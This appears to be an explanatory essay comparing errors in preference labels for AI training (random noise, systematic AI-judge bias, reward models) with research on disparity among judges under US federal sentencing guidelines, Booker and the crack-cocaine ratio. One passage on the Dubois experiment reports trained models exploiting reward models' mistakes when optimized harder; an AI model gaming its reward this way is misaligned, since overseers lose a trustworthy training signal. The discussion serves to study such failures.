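Reversing a fraction ε of labels at random multiplies the distance between A's share of the labels and 50% by 1 − 2ε. If 90% of error-free labels would favor A and 30% of labels are reversed, 66% of labels still favor A. A stays ahead whenever ε is below one half. In the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead falls from about 2.2 points to 0.66, but the last stage of training can turn that smaller lead into a near-certain choice.

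Developers need more data when labels contain random errors. If a fraction ε of labels is wrong at random, the average's distance from 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so developers need about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect that distance equally reliably. That is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are wrong, 6.25 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

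Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same multiplier for a version of direct preference optimization that corrects for a known error rate. They tested it by training a small language model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels reversed at random. A separate model scored how positive the reviews were. With ordinary training, the reviews scored 0.99 on clean labels and 0.88 on noisy ones. With the corrected method, they scored 0.99 on noisy labels. Random errors are thus fairly harmless only if developers allow for them, which usually requires estimating the error rate.

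Collecting more labels from the same source does not remove a systematic error. If an AI judge always prefers the wrong answer when the user is taking another medicine, a million more of its labels will only reinforce the mistake in the reward model. Human errors can also be systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under similar conditions may shift their judgments in the same direction on particular kinds of prompt. A reward model is then likely to learn the shift, because it looks the same as a real preference in the labels.

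Dubois and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that allow a comparison of how noise and bias affect trained models. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources: human annotators, a single GPT-4 judge, and a pool of 13 AI judges with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate human inconsistency. They measured variance by how often a single label differed from the majority, and bias by how often the majority differed from the human majority. People then compared each trained model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

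| Source of labels | Bias | Variance | Answers people preferred to the older model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0, by definition | 0.35 | 55% |
| One GPT-4 judge | 0.33 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Noisy pool of AI judges | 0.35 | 0.43 | 43% |
| No preference training | n/a | n/a | 44% |

The two AI sources were about equally biased, and the more consistent one produced a much better model. The human labels were far noisier than GPT-4's but produced an even better model. Both results fit the equation. However, the comparison favors people, since they set the standard for bias and did the final evaluation. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current judge might have less bias by this measure.

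In the experiment, noise also caused a problem that the label multiplier does not measure. When Dubois and colleagues optimized harder against reward models trained on noisy labels, the resulting models first improved and then got worse, because they began to exploit the reward models' mistakes. Training on GPT-4's labels showed no such decline. But the same GPT-4 judge also evaluated the results in that comparison, so it could not detect any bias it shared with the training data.

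Other evidence fits the theory less well. In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) reversed between 5% and 75% of labels before training a model and found no clear effect on its score. With labels from GPT-4 Turbo, the model scored 6.99 out of 10 with no labels reversed and 6.98 with 75% reversed. This probably reflects the experiment more than the effect of noise. Training on unreversed human labels only moved the score from 6.75 to 6.72, so the test seems to have been barely sensitive to the labels.

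The same study found that one training method worked better with GPT-4 Turbo's labels than with human ones. Three annotators compared the two models' answers without knowing which model was which. They preferred the model trained on AI labels in 63 cases and the model trained on human labels in 46, with 51 ties. This gap could easily be due to chance, and a second training method gave the opposite ranking on the benchmark.

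### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing consistent procedures with expert judgment long before language models existed. The best-known early review is a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. A passage reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes Ernest Burgess's research predicting which prisoners would succeed on parole. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of crime and length of sentence, and counted how many were favorable.

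Two prison psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. They could also set cases aside as "doubtful", and nobody knows how many cases they excluded this way, so the comparison may overstate their accuracy.

Later reviews of many more studies reached a similar conclusion. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, covered 136 studies and concluded that formulas almost always did as well as human judgment or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33–47%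 of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6–16%. In many studies, the two were about equally accurate.

The formulas don't have to be sophisticated. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), Dawes distinguished proper models, which use the statistically best weight for each piece of information, from improper ones, whose weights come from intuition or are all equal. He showed that even improper models tend to beat expert intuition. A crude formula's weights are obviously flawed, but it applies them the same way every time.

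The clearest evidence that consistency itself helps comes from *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970). Goldberg reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he built a formula that predicted the psychologist's judgments from the patients' scores. He didn't use the correct diagnoses to build the formulas, so each could reflect only how that psychologist tended to weigh the scores.

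On average, the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Dawes reports that the psychologists' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas. A formula that gave every score equal weight reached 0.34.

An equation that Doherty and colleagues use helps to explain the result:

accuracy ≈ G × R_e × R_s

G measures how well the judge's weights match the best ones, R_e measures how predictable the outcome is, and R_s measures how consistently judges apply their own weights. An imitation keeps the psychologist's G but raises R_s to 1. It therefore keeps any bias in the weights while removing the effects of fatigue and distraction. It also loses any insight that a simple formula cannot express, which may be why the gain was only 0.03.

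A reward model resembles Goldberg's formulas in this respect. Developers fit it to the labels of many inconsistent people, and it then gives the same answer the same score every time. Developers can therefore get consistent training scores without replacing the annotators with an AI judge. An AI judge provides cheaper labels, and because they are less noisy, the reward model needs fewer of them. The labels also carry any biases the judge has.

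### When there is no outcome to predict

All of these studies rely on an outcome that researchers could check. They could find out whether a prisoner had violated parole, and the patients in Goldberg's data had a diagnosis based on fuller information than the questionnaire. Dawes limits his claim to the prediction of a numerical outcome. Value-laden feedback has no such outcome. Researchers could follow users for five years and still not know whether it was better to state the painkiller dose or to send the user to a doctor, unless they first decided how to weigh convenience against risk.

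The same difficulty affects the derivation at the start of this section, which assumed a true score t. Prospect quotes the book's admission that "The error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments", and objects that criminal sentencing, one of the book's main examples, is an evaluative judgment. Without a true value, an observer can still measure how much judges differ, but cannot infer that reducing the differences brings them closer to the right answer.

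One response is to choose a measurable target. Amin and colleagues define it as the share of a group who would give a particular judgment. Suppose 60% of people prefer the painkiller answer that states the dose, making the target 0.6. One random person's vote is either 1 or 0, so its mean squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An AI judge that always picks the answer with the dose has an error of 0.4² = 0.16, which is lower than one person's but higher than the 0.12 from averaging two people's votes. If the developer instead asks the judge to estimate the share, and its estimate is 55%, the error is only 0.0025, which would take the average of 96 people's votes to match.

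Amin and colleagues tested this approach on 120 online comments. At least 50 members of each target group had said whether they personally found a comment toxic, and the AI models estimated what percentage of the group would find it toxic. For women's judgments, one AI estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. Any one woman's label was a poor guide to the group's average, even though she was not mistaken about her own view.

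The advantage has limits. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, a model's errors grew as the target group became more specific, and were generally larger for less common groups. Asking models to reason before answering often made their estimates worse, and they tended to drift from estimating what people would think to applying a definition of toxicity themselves. Training after pre-training also cut the models' variance to about a tenth but generally increased their bias, so a model can become more consistent while becoming less representative.

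Even with a measurable target, someone has to make a value judgment about whose opinions to average and whether to aim for the average at all. Doctors and the general public might disagree about the painkiller question, and accurate estimates of both views would not show which one the chatbot should follow.

### Sentences and labels

Differences between judges can be unjust even if nobody can say which sentence is correct, because a defendant has a fair complaint if the length of a prison term depends on which judge happens to hear the case. Sibony and Sunstein cite a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges typically differed by 3.5 years. They suggest that this much variation could violate the principle of equal treatment.

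That argument applies only partly to preference labels. A prison sentence affects one person. Someone who serves two years too many is still harmed if another judge gives a stranger two years too few, even though the errors cancel on average. A developer, however, pools each preference label with thousands of others before it affects a user. If one annotator is too cautious about medicines and another is too relaxed, the reward model may learn something between the two, and every user then gets the same trained model.

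Equal treatment therefore matters mainly in how the trained model behaves. Two people in the same position should get equally good answers, even if one writes less fluently or words the question differently. Agreement among the labels is weak evidence of this, because a perfectly consistent judge that penalizes clumsy spelling can teach a model to give some people worse help. Noisy labels can still produce a model that treats such users alike. A developer who cares about equal treatment should test the model's answers directly.

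Pooling works less well for unusual questions. For a question about a rare drug interaction, or one in a language that only two of the annotators read, the training data may contain only a handful of similar comparisons. One annotator's habits can then pass into the model almost unchanged, and the answers people get to such questions depend on who labeled those comparisons, much as the outcome of a defendant's case depends on which judge hears it.

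## What sentencing guidelines did to differences between judges

In 1987, the US federal courts began using detailed sentencing guidelines, which Congress had ordered largely to stop prison terms from depending on which judge heard the case. The guidelines took away much of judges' discretion until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Researchers could therefore study the same court system before the guidelines, while they were binding, and after they became advisory.

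### What counts as disparity

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) distinguishes three kinds of variation in sentences. Proportional variation is justified by relevant differences between crimes or offenders. Disproportional variation occurs when the same decision-makers treat cases differently without such a justification. Disparity is variation that comes from who decides the case. In principle, one could observe disparity by sending the same defendant through the courts many times, with a different judge and prosecutor each time.

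In an invented example from Anderson and colleagues' paper, Judge Harsh gives a fraudster 11 months and a violent offender 63, while Judge Lenient gives them 9 and 57. The gaps of two and six months between the judges are disparity. The 52-month gap between Judge Harsh's two sentences is proportional only if violence deserves that much more punishment than fraud. Researchers can measure disparity without settling that question, which is one reason Anderson and colleagues measured only disparity.

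A court with only one judge has no disparity between judges, even if that judge punishes trivial crimes as heavily as serious ones. Similarly, if a developer replaces all its annotators with a single AI judge, differences between annotators disappear, but the AI judge may still treat a question about vitamin tablets as warily as one about morphine.

### Twenty years or three

Before the guidelines, a federal judge could usually impose any sentence up to the maximum in the statute, and appeals courts almost never reviewed the choice. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, called this range of choice "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claimed to follow the rule of law. In his 1973 book *Criminal Sentences*, he wrote that some judges gave the maximum sentence to men who had refused the military draft on principle, while others gave them almost no prison time.

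Frankel was troubled that two judges, each speaking for the same community, could differ so much about the same crime. He did not think his argument depended on which judges were right.

He also helped organize an experiment in the Second Circuit, which covers the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Fifty judges received identical reports on the same defendants and wrote down the sentences they would impose. In one case, the most severe judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient chose three years. According to Anderson and colleagues, judges across the whole group disagreed, not just a few extreme ones.

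Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) point out in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* that a handful of judges in the experiment were consistently harsh or lenient, but most had similar averages across the 20 defendants and disagreed about which defendants deserved the longer sentences. In Sibony and Sunstein's terms, the judges showed more pattern noise than level noise.

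The experiment probably exaggerated the differences between judges. They replied by mail, without seeing a defendant or hearing from lawyers, and the organizers did not tell them what to assume about parole, under which prisoners often served a third to two-thirds of their sentences. A judge who wanted someone to spend four years in prison might have written down four years, or twelve to allow for parole. A later reanalysis attributed much of the apparent difference to judges' different assumptions about how long the defendant would serve.

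### A table with 258 boxes

The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 created the US Sentencing Commission to write the guidelines, which apply to crimes committed after November 1, 1987. The guidelines center on a table with 43 rows and six columns. Each row is an offense level, a score for the seriousness of the crime, and each column is a criminal history category, which depends mainly on past convictions. The box where the row and column meet gives a range of months in prison. By law, the top of a range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is larger.

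Suppose a man with no criminal record takes $5,000 from a bank, without a weapon or a death threat, and promptly pleads guilty. Under the current manual, robbery starts at level 20. Taking a bank's money adds two levels, and an early admission of responsibility subtracts three:

20 + 2 − 3 = 19

A robbery defendant at level 19 in the lowest criminal history category faces a range of 30 to 37 months. Two recent prison terms of two years each would move him to the third category, where the range for the same level is 37 to 46 months. If he had no record but carried a gun, his offense would be five levels higher and the range would be 51 to 63 months. The robbery statute allows any sentence up to 20 years, so in the first case the guidelines narrow a span of 240 months to seven months.

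In Kaplow's terms, the original guidelines were a very detailed rule, because the Commission settled most of their content before any case arose. Judges could still choose any sentence within the range. They could depart from the range mainly if the defendant had helped prosecute someone else and the prosecutor requested a departure, or if the case involved a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered. The judge had to state reasons for such a departure, and the losing side could appeal.

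By the mid-1990s, Anderson and colleagues report, judges were departing from the guidelines in nearly 20% of cases because the defendant had helped prosecutors, and in another 10–12% because of unusual circumstances. Lawyers on both sides could also agree on the facts that determined the offense level, so some ranges were partly negotiated. It was not obvious in advance that such a system would make judges' sentences much more similar.

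### How far the gap narrowed

Comparing judges' average sentences is misleading if some judges get more serious cases than others. Many federal courthouses avoid this by assigning cases at random. Some clerks drew judges' names from a deck of cards, and others pulled envelopes from a spinning drum. With enough cases, judges in the same courthouse receive similar mixes, so a lasting difference in their average sentences must come from how they handle their cases.

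Anderson and colleagues applied this idea to 77,201 cases filed in 26 court offices between July 1981 and December 1993. They interviewed clerks about how cases were assigned, and checked whether judges in each office received similar shares of drug, violent, fraud and other cases. They dropped 23 offices where the shares looked too uneven. Then they estimated the expected gap between two judges in the same office, as a percentage of the average sentence there.

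Raw averages exaggerate this gap, because some judges get more serious cases by chance even when cases are assigned at random. For 1986–87, the raw figures implied a gap of about 31%. But when the researchers simulated identical judges by assigning them real sentences at random, the gap was still about 24%. So they used a statistical model that separates lasting differences between judges from chance variation.

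| | 1986–87 | 1988–93 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gap between two judges, as a share of the average sentence | 17% | 11% |
| Average sentence, counting cases with no prison time as zero | 29 months | 35 months |
| Expected gap in months | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The gap narrowed by about a third as a percentage but by only a fifth in months, because sentences became longer. If the average had stayed at 29 months, a gap of 11% would have been 3.2 months. The gap would have grown to about six months if judges had stayed 17% apart while sentences lengthened. The percentage is the better measure of how closely judges agree, but the gap in months shows how much the choice of judge affects the length of a defendant's sentence.

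The estimated drop of about six percentage points is also fairly imprecise. Its standard error is two points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from two to ten. Most comparisons that followed the same judges over time gave similar results, with the gap falling from 17–18% to between 8% and 13%. The most cautious version, which left out the transitional year of 1988, showed a drop small enough to be due to chance.

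Judges' relative severity was quite stable before the guidelines. It correlated at about 0.7 from one two-year period to the next, so a judge who was harsh in 1983 was usually still harsh in 1985. This stable part of the disparity came from settled differences in outlook rather than moods, much like the judgment policies that Doherty and colleagues describe. The guidelines therefore reduced differences that many judges would have defended as their considered views.

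### A smaller share of a larger spread

Hofer and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Sentencing Commission, also relied on random assignment, but they calculated how much of the total variation in sentences the judge's identity accounted for. They compared 1984–85 with 1994–95 to avoid the years when judges were still applying the old law to many cases. In nine cities where the same 42 judges served in both periods, the judge's share fell from 2.32% to 1.24%. In 41 cities, where many of the judges had changed, it fell from 2.40% to 1.64%.

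A fall of nearly half sounds impressive, but the judge's typical effect on a sentence in the nine cities barely changed, going from 7.87 months to 7.61. The two results are compatible because of how the share works:

judge's share = (judge's effect in months / standard deviation of all sentences)²

The figures imply that the standard deviation, a measure of how widely sentences vary, rose from about 52 months to 68 because very long sentences had become more common. Differences between judges therefore made up a smaller share of the total variation, even though their effect on a defendant's prison time, measured in months, was roughly the same.

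Both studies also miss much of the disagreement between judges. Suppose one judge gives two years for fraud and six for drug dealing, while another does the reverse. If each hears as many fraud cases as drug cases, both average four years and neither study would detect a disparity, although each defendant's sentence depends heavily on the judge. Hofer and colleagues therefore call differences in average severity the "tip of the iceberg".

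Judges' average sentences hide their different reactions to particular kinds of case, which can explain several times more of the variation than overall severity does. Joel Waldfogel, an economist, studied sentences from northern California before the guidelines and found that judges' overall severity explained 2.3% of the variation, while these reactions explained another 9%. Hofer and colleagues tested whether the guidelines had reduced this second kind of difference and got conflicting results. Its share of the variation rose from 5.15% to 6.94% in the nine cities and fell from 6.04% to 4.80% in the 41.

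Their results for individual crimes, from the larger group of cities, were also mixed.

| Crime | Judge's share of variation, 1984–85 | Judge's share of variation, 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Fraud | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| Immigration | 5.9% | 10.4% |
| Robbery | 15.8% | 18.9% |

Some of these shares may be high because each judge heard few cases of a given type, which increases the effect of chance. Even so, they give little reason to think that detailed rules make judges sentence more alike in every kind of case. Over half of defendants were in drug or fraud cases, so the improvement there affected more people.

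Developers could miss the same problem among annotators. One annotator might be cautious about medicines and relaxed about politics, while another is the opposite. If a developer checks only how often each picks the more cautious answer, the two will look interchangeable.

### Parole, minimum sentences and caseloads

Changes in parole make the 1987 reform hard to evaluate. Under the old system, a parole board decided when to release most prisoners, using a table much like the one the Commission later adopted. Two people sentenced to six and nine years for similar crimes might have left prison at about the same time. The 1984 Act abolished parole for new crimes, so a gap between two sentences became a nearly equal gap in time served. Anderson and colleagues measured only the sentences judges announced, so their figures may overstate how much the reform equalized time served.

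The Commission's 1991 evaluation supports this concern. It compared eight groups of similar offenders before and after the guidelines, and variation in announced sentences fell in all eight. Among unarmed bank robbers with earlier convictions, for example, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles fell from 138 months to 26. But the reduction in expected time served was statistically significant in only three groups. Hofer and colleagues still count this as a success, because the new system achieved at least as much uniformity without parole boards. Anderson and colleagues are less impressed by the evaluation as a whole, because the Commission matched offenders on the factors its own guidelines treated as relevant, which made the new sentences almost certain to look more uniform.

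Minimum sentences set by Congress are another possible explanation for the fall in disparity. A 1986 law required judges to impose long prison terms for most federal drug crimes, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that it contributed substantially to the fall. The timing fits. Most of the fall came between 1986–87 and 1988–89, when only about half of newly filed cases came under the guidelines. Disparity then leveled off, although the guidelines covered more cases each year. The cause matters less for the question of whether limiting discretion reduces disparity, since mandatory minimums limit discretion even more tightly than guidelines do.

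Changes in the mix of cases explain little of the drop in differences between judges. Drug cases rose from 21% of the sample in 1982–83 to 33% in 1992–93. But when Anderson and colleagues adjusted every judge's caseload to the 1986–87 mix, the expected gap between judges still fell from 16% in 1986–87 to 8% in 1988–89.

Two other studies found little or no improvement. Waldfogel compared judges in three courts and found that their typical distance from the local average rose from 4.2 months to 9.9 in Connecticut and from 5.8 to 10.4 in Manhattan, but hardly changed in San Francisco. Abigail Payne, also an economist, studied three courts in New York and Pennsylvania and found that the results varied by crime, city and measure. Both studies included years when many defendants still came under the old law, which would dilute any effect of the guidelines.

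The choice of measure seems to matter at least as much. When Hofer and colleagues repeated Waldfogel's analysis with their own data, their results matched his when they measured differences in months, but disparity fell in all three cities when they measured the judge's share of total variation. The guidelines probably brought judges closer together relative to the length and spread of sentences. The evidence that they reduced how much prison time depended on the choice of judge is much weaker.

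Differences between cities may have grown. In the 41 cities that Hofer and colleagues studied, the share of variation in sentences associated with the city rose from 1.81% to 5.64%, and for drug crimes alone it rose from 6.2% to 12.7%. Cases aren't randomly assigned to cities, so this could reflect different crimes, different habits among prosecutors, or local resistance to national rules. *Legal Change and Sentencing Norms in the Wake of Booker*, a later study of drug cases, concludes that courts largely absorbed national reforms into their established local practices.

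### After Booker

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the constitutional right to a jury trial, because judges were finding facts that increased sentences. To fix this, the Court made the guidelines advisory. Judges still had to calculate the range, but they could impose a different sentence after considering the general purposes of punishment. In 2007, the Court held in *Gall v. United States* that appeals courts must defer to trial judges even when a sentence falls outside the range, and in *Kimbrough v. United States* that judges may reject the Commission's policies.

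If the guidelines had been making judges' sentences more alike, those sentences should have differed more once judges were free to ignore the guidelines. This is in some ways a cleaner test than the one in 1987, because Congress had abolished parole long before, so an announced sentence meant about the same time in prison before and after the change.

Yang (2014), *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, was the first national study of this question and used records linking almost 400,000 defendants to their judges. Disparities between judges doubled after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory. Democratic and female judges were more likely to use their new discretion. Judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the mandatory system. Experienced judges may follow the guidelines out of habit,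 in which case the full effect of making them advisory would appear only as those judges retire. Yang attributes part of the disparity to prosecutors, who seem to choose some charges based on the judge.

An earlier study by Ryan Scott, a law professor, followed ten judges in one Boston courthouse as such a split developed. According to Yang's 2013 draft, Scott found that the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, sentences from lenient and harsh judges differed by more than two years. Some judges went below the guideline range about 16% of the time, just as they had before *Booker*, while others now did so in as many as 53% of cases. Ten judges in one city are too few to represent the country, but the national results are in the same direction.

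The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) studied judges in 30 large cities between 2005 and 2017. It calculated the average percentage difference between each judge's sentences and the bottom of the guideline range, then compared it with the average for the judge's city. The spread is the gap between the averages of the most severe and most lenient judges in a city. If the guideline minimum is 100 months, a spread of 20 percentage points means that these two judges' sentences typically differ by 20 months.

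| | From *Booker* to *Gall* (2005–07) | After *Gall* (2007–11) | 2011–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spread, in percentage points | 18.2 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Average standard deviation, in percentage points | 5.8 | 7.7 | 8.3 |

The spread depends on one extreme judge at each end, so the standard deviation is more reliable. It rose by 43% over the period, and three-quarters of that increase came between the first two columns. Differences between judges therefore grew most after *Gall* weakened appellate review, and more slowly afterwards. The figures begin after *Booker*, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of that decision itself.

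The spread between judges grew in 25 of the 30 cities, but Law360, a legal news service, notes that it shrank in Oklahoma City as sentences there fell further below the guidelines. Judges with more discretion can still depart from the guidelines in the same direction, perhaps because they agree on what is wrong with them.

Differences between judges in the same courthouse still ranged from none to several years in a later study by TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University that collects federal court records. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compared the median sentences of 873 judges, who together sentenced 301,326 defendants between 2016 and 2020. In five of the 159 courthouses, judges' medians differed by more than 60 months. In seven there was no difference, and in another thirty it was six months or less. These comparisons rely on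 courts assigning cases at random, which they generally do, although the offices that Anderson and colleagues had to exclude suggest that courts do not always follow this practice closely. Still, a gap of five years is hard to explain by differences in the judges' cases alone.

In a 2010 survey by the Commission, 75% of federal trial judges said advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the mandatory version. Judges may value their own discretion too highly, which would fit Schauer's argument about overconfident officials. But they also see details of cases that no measure of disparity records, and some of the growing differences between them may come from judges making better decisions now that they can use those details.

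### The range as a benchmark

Until recently, judges calculated the guideline range, considered whether any departure in the manual applied, and then weighed the broader factors in the sentencing statute, such as the defendant's history and the need to protect the public. After *Booker*, departures lost much of their purpose, because a judge who wanted to go outside the range could usually do so based on the statutory factors.

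On November 1, 2025, the Commission removed the second step and deleted most of the manual's departure provisions, but kept a few, including the one for defendants who help prosecutors. Judges now calculate the range as a benchmark and then weigh the individual factors. In legal form, the guidelines have changed from a detailed rule with listed exceptions to something closer to a standard with a numerical starting point.

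The Commission expected sentences to stay much the same, because judges can still rely on any fact that used to justify a departure. Differences between judges could still change slowly. The old provisions described particular kinds of unusual case, and some specified how far a judge should adjust the sentence. The judge sentencing the unarmed bank robber still has to start from 30 to 37 months and give reasons for going outside that range, but now has less official guidance on which reasons should count and how much weight to give each.

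## When uniform sentences were the wrong sentences

Judges may give more similar sentences because a rule makes all of them ignore something important. This can produce unwarranted uniformity, in which people receive the same sentence even though their cases differ in ways that should matter. Studies of disparity would still count the smaller differences between judges as progress.

Suppose a drug courier deserves three years in prison and the organizer who hired him deserves fifteen. One judge gives them two and thirteen years, and another gives them four and seventeen. On average, the sentences are off by a year and a half. Then a new rule bases sentences only on the weight of the drugs, which is the same for both men, so both must get ten years. The gap between the judges disappears, but the average error rises to six years.

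The new rule would look like a complete success on a measure of disparity, because such a measure compares judges' sentences with one another and not with what defendants deserve. To detect unwarranted uniformity, someone first has to decide which differences between defendants should affect their sentences.

### Drug weight and financial loss

The federal guidelines rely heavily on quantities. In a drug case, the offense level starts from the type and weight of the drug, and in a fraud case it depends largely on the money lost. A courier who drives a suitcase of drugs across a border for a few hundred dollars starts at the same level as the person who owns the drugs. The guidelines then adjust for each defendant's role, but the minimum sentences that Congress tied to drug weight do not.

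Stephen Schulhofer, a law professor, concluded in 1992 that the most serious problem in drug cases was excessive uniformity, not disparity. He relied on interviews and other qualitative evidence. He mainly blamed mandatory minimums and appeals courts that had read judges' power to depart from the guidelines too narrowly. He did not think this discredited guidelines in general.

Alschuler (1991) was more hostile in *Failure of Sentencing Guidelines*, calling the move from individualized to "aggregated" sentences, which treat offenders as members of broad categories, a backward step in the search for just punishment. He linked this move to a shift toward punishing people for the harm they cause. Weight and financial loss are rough measures of harm but reveal little about what a defendant knew, intended or gained.

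Alschuler returned to the subject in *Disparity* (2005), where he argued that even as written, the guidelines often fail to treat similar offenders alike. He also criticized researchers who treat any difference in sentences as justified if the guidelines call for it. Researchers who use the guidelines' own categories to decide which cases are alike cannot discover that the categories are wrong.

A fixed number can also become wrong without anyone changing it. The guidelines' loss table sets offense levels by dollar amounts, so inflation gradually increased the punishment for stealing the same real value. Amendments due to take effect on November 1, 2026, adjust those amounts for the first time in more than a decade, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Commission also considered restructuring the table and adding a guideline for noneconomic harm but left both out of the final package, Law360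 reported in *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*.

### One hundred to one

For more than twenty years, federal sentencing law treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. Dealers make crack by turning powder into solid "rocks" that people smoke. Both forms have the same active ingredient and the same effects on the body, although smoking crack gives a faster, shorter and more intense high than inhaling powder.

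Suppose a supplier sells 500 grams of powder cocaine, and one customer buys a little over a tenth of it and turns it into 50 grams of crack. Neither has a criminal record. Under the guidelines in force until 2007, the supplier started at level 26, with a range of 63 to 78 months. The customer's 50 grams counted as 5,000 grams of powder, which meant level 32 and a range of 121 to 151 months, nearly twice the supplier's.

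The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007) traces the ratio to the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986. Congress wanted at least ten years in prison for "major" dealers and five for "serious" ones, and used drug weight to tell them apart. It set the five-year minimum at 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder, and the ten-year minimum at 50 or 5,000 grams. Crack was fairly new, and Congress apparently believed that it was highly addictive and especially harmful to unborn children, and that its users and dealers were more violent.

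The statute set only two thresholds for each drug. The Sentencing Commission, which was then writing its first guidelines, applied the same ratio to every other quantity. For most crimes, it started from data on past sentences, including 10,000 reports on individual defendants, but for drugs it used the weights in the statute.

Judges had to apply the ratio consistently. Once a court had found the type and weight of the drug, the table fixed the starting level. A judge could depart from that level if a case was unusual, but a case was not unusual just because the drug was crack.

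The U.S. Sentencing Commission reported in 2002 that most of the assumptions behind the ratio were wrong or out of date. Crack and powder had identical effects on unborn children, and the epidemic among young people had never reached the feared scale. Three-quarters of federal crack offenders in 2000 had no personal involvement with a weapon, and only 2.3% had fired one. The Commission still considered crack more addictive for the typical user, but not enough to justify the ratio.

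Because the ratio was partly meant to punish violence, it punished nonviolent dealers for violence they had not committed. It also left little extra punishment for violent dealers, apart from a two-level increase for possessing a dangerous weapon. The Commission called this "inappropriate sentencing uniformity".

The crack penalties fell mainly on minor dealers and on black defendants. Two-thirds of federal crack offenders sold drugs at street level, and about 85% of those subject to the penalties in 2000 were black. More than a quarter of crack cases involved less than 25 grams, compared with 2.7% of powder cases. For trafficking amounts that small, the average sentence was 64.8 months for crack and 13.6 months for powder.

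The Commission first tried to remove the ratio in 1995, by a vote of four to three.

| Year | Proposal or change | Grams of powder treated like one gram of crack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Statute | 100 | In force |
| 1995 | Commission's amendment | 1 | Congress rejected it |
| 1997 | Commission's recommendation | 5 | Congress did not act |
| 2002 | Commission's recommendation | 20 or fewer | Congress did not act |
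| 2007 | Commission's change to the guidelines | 25 to 80, depending on the offense level | In force, but minimum sentences unchanged |
| 2010 | Fair Sentencing Act | About 18 | In force |

### What *Kimbrough* changed

Derrick Kimbrough pleaded guilty in Virginia to offenses involving 56 grams of crack, 92.1 grams of powder cocaine and a gun. His guideline range was 228 to 270 months. If all the cocaine had been powder, it would have been 97 to 106 months. The trial judge thought the crack guidelines produced unjust sentences and gave him 180 months, the lowest term the statutes allowed. An appeals court overturned the sentence because its precedents did not let judges go outside the range merely for disagreeing with the guidelines' crack-to-powder ratio.

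The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. Because *Booker* had made the guidelines advisory, a judge could decide that the ratio produced too long a sentence even in an ordinary case. The Court saw less reason to defer to the crack guidelines than to others, because the Commission had not based them on its usual research and had since criticized them. *Spears v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2009) confirmed that a judge could depart from the ratio solely because of a policy disagreement with it.

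The government had warned that people who did the same thing would now get different sentences from different judges. The Court accepted that advisory guidelines would make sentences somewhat less uniform. It told judges to weigh these differences against "any unwarranted disparity created by the crack/powder ratio itself".

Suppose the right sentence was 100 months, roughly what Kimbrough would have faced for powder cocaine. If every judge gives 228 months, they all agree and are all wrong by 128 months. If half of them reduce the sentence to 180 months, two randomly chosen judges may differ by 48 months, but the average error falls to 104. Differences between judges grew most after *Gall*, which the Court decided on the same day as *Kimbrough*. Some of that growth could have come from judges correcting a shared error, although nobody has measured how much.

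*Federal Sentencing Disparity* (Rhodes, Kling and colleagues, 2015) shows that the Fair Sentencing Act raised the crack thresholds for minimum sentences to 28 and 280 grams and left the powder thresholds at 500 and 5,000 grams. The customer with 50 grams of crack now faces a five-year minimum instead of a ten-year one. The supplier, who sold far more cocaine, faces the same five-year minimum.

Correcting the rule did not automatically correct the sentences already imposed under it. Congress did not let courts apply the 2010 law to older crack cases until the First Step Act of 2018. Reason's *Why prisoners continue to serve sentences that Congress has deemed unjust* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court calls reforms that exclude existing prisoners "the norm". The Court has also ruled that prisoners cannot cite later cuts to minimum sentences as a reason for compassionate release, according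 to Law360's *Top Court Turns Away Sentencing Disparity Appeal*.

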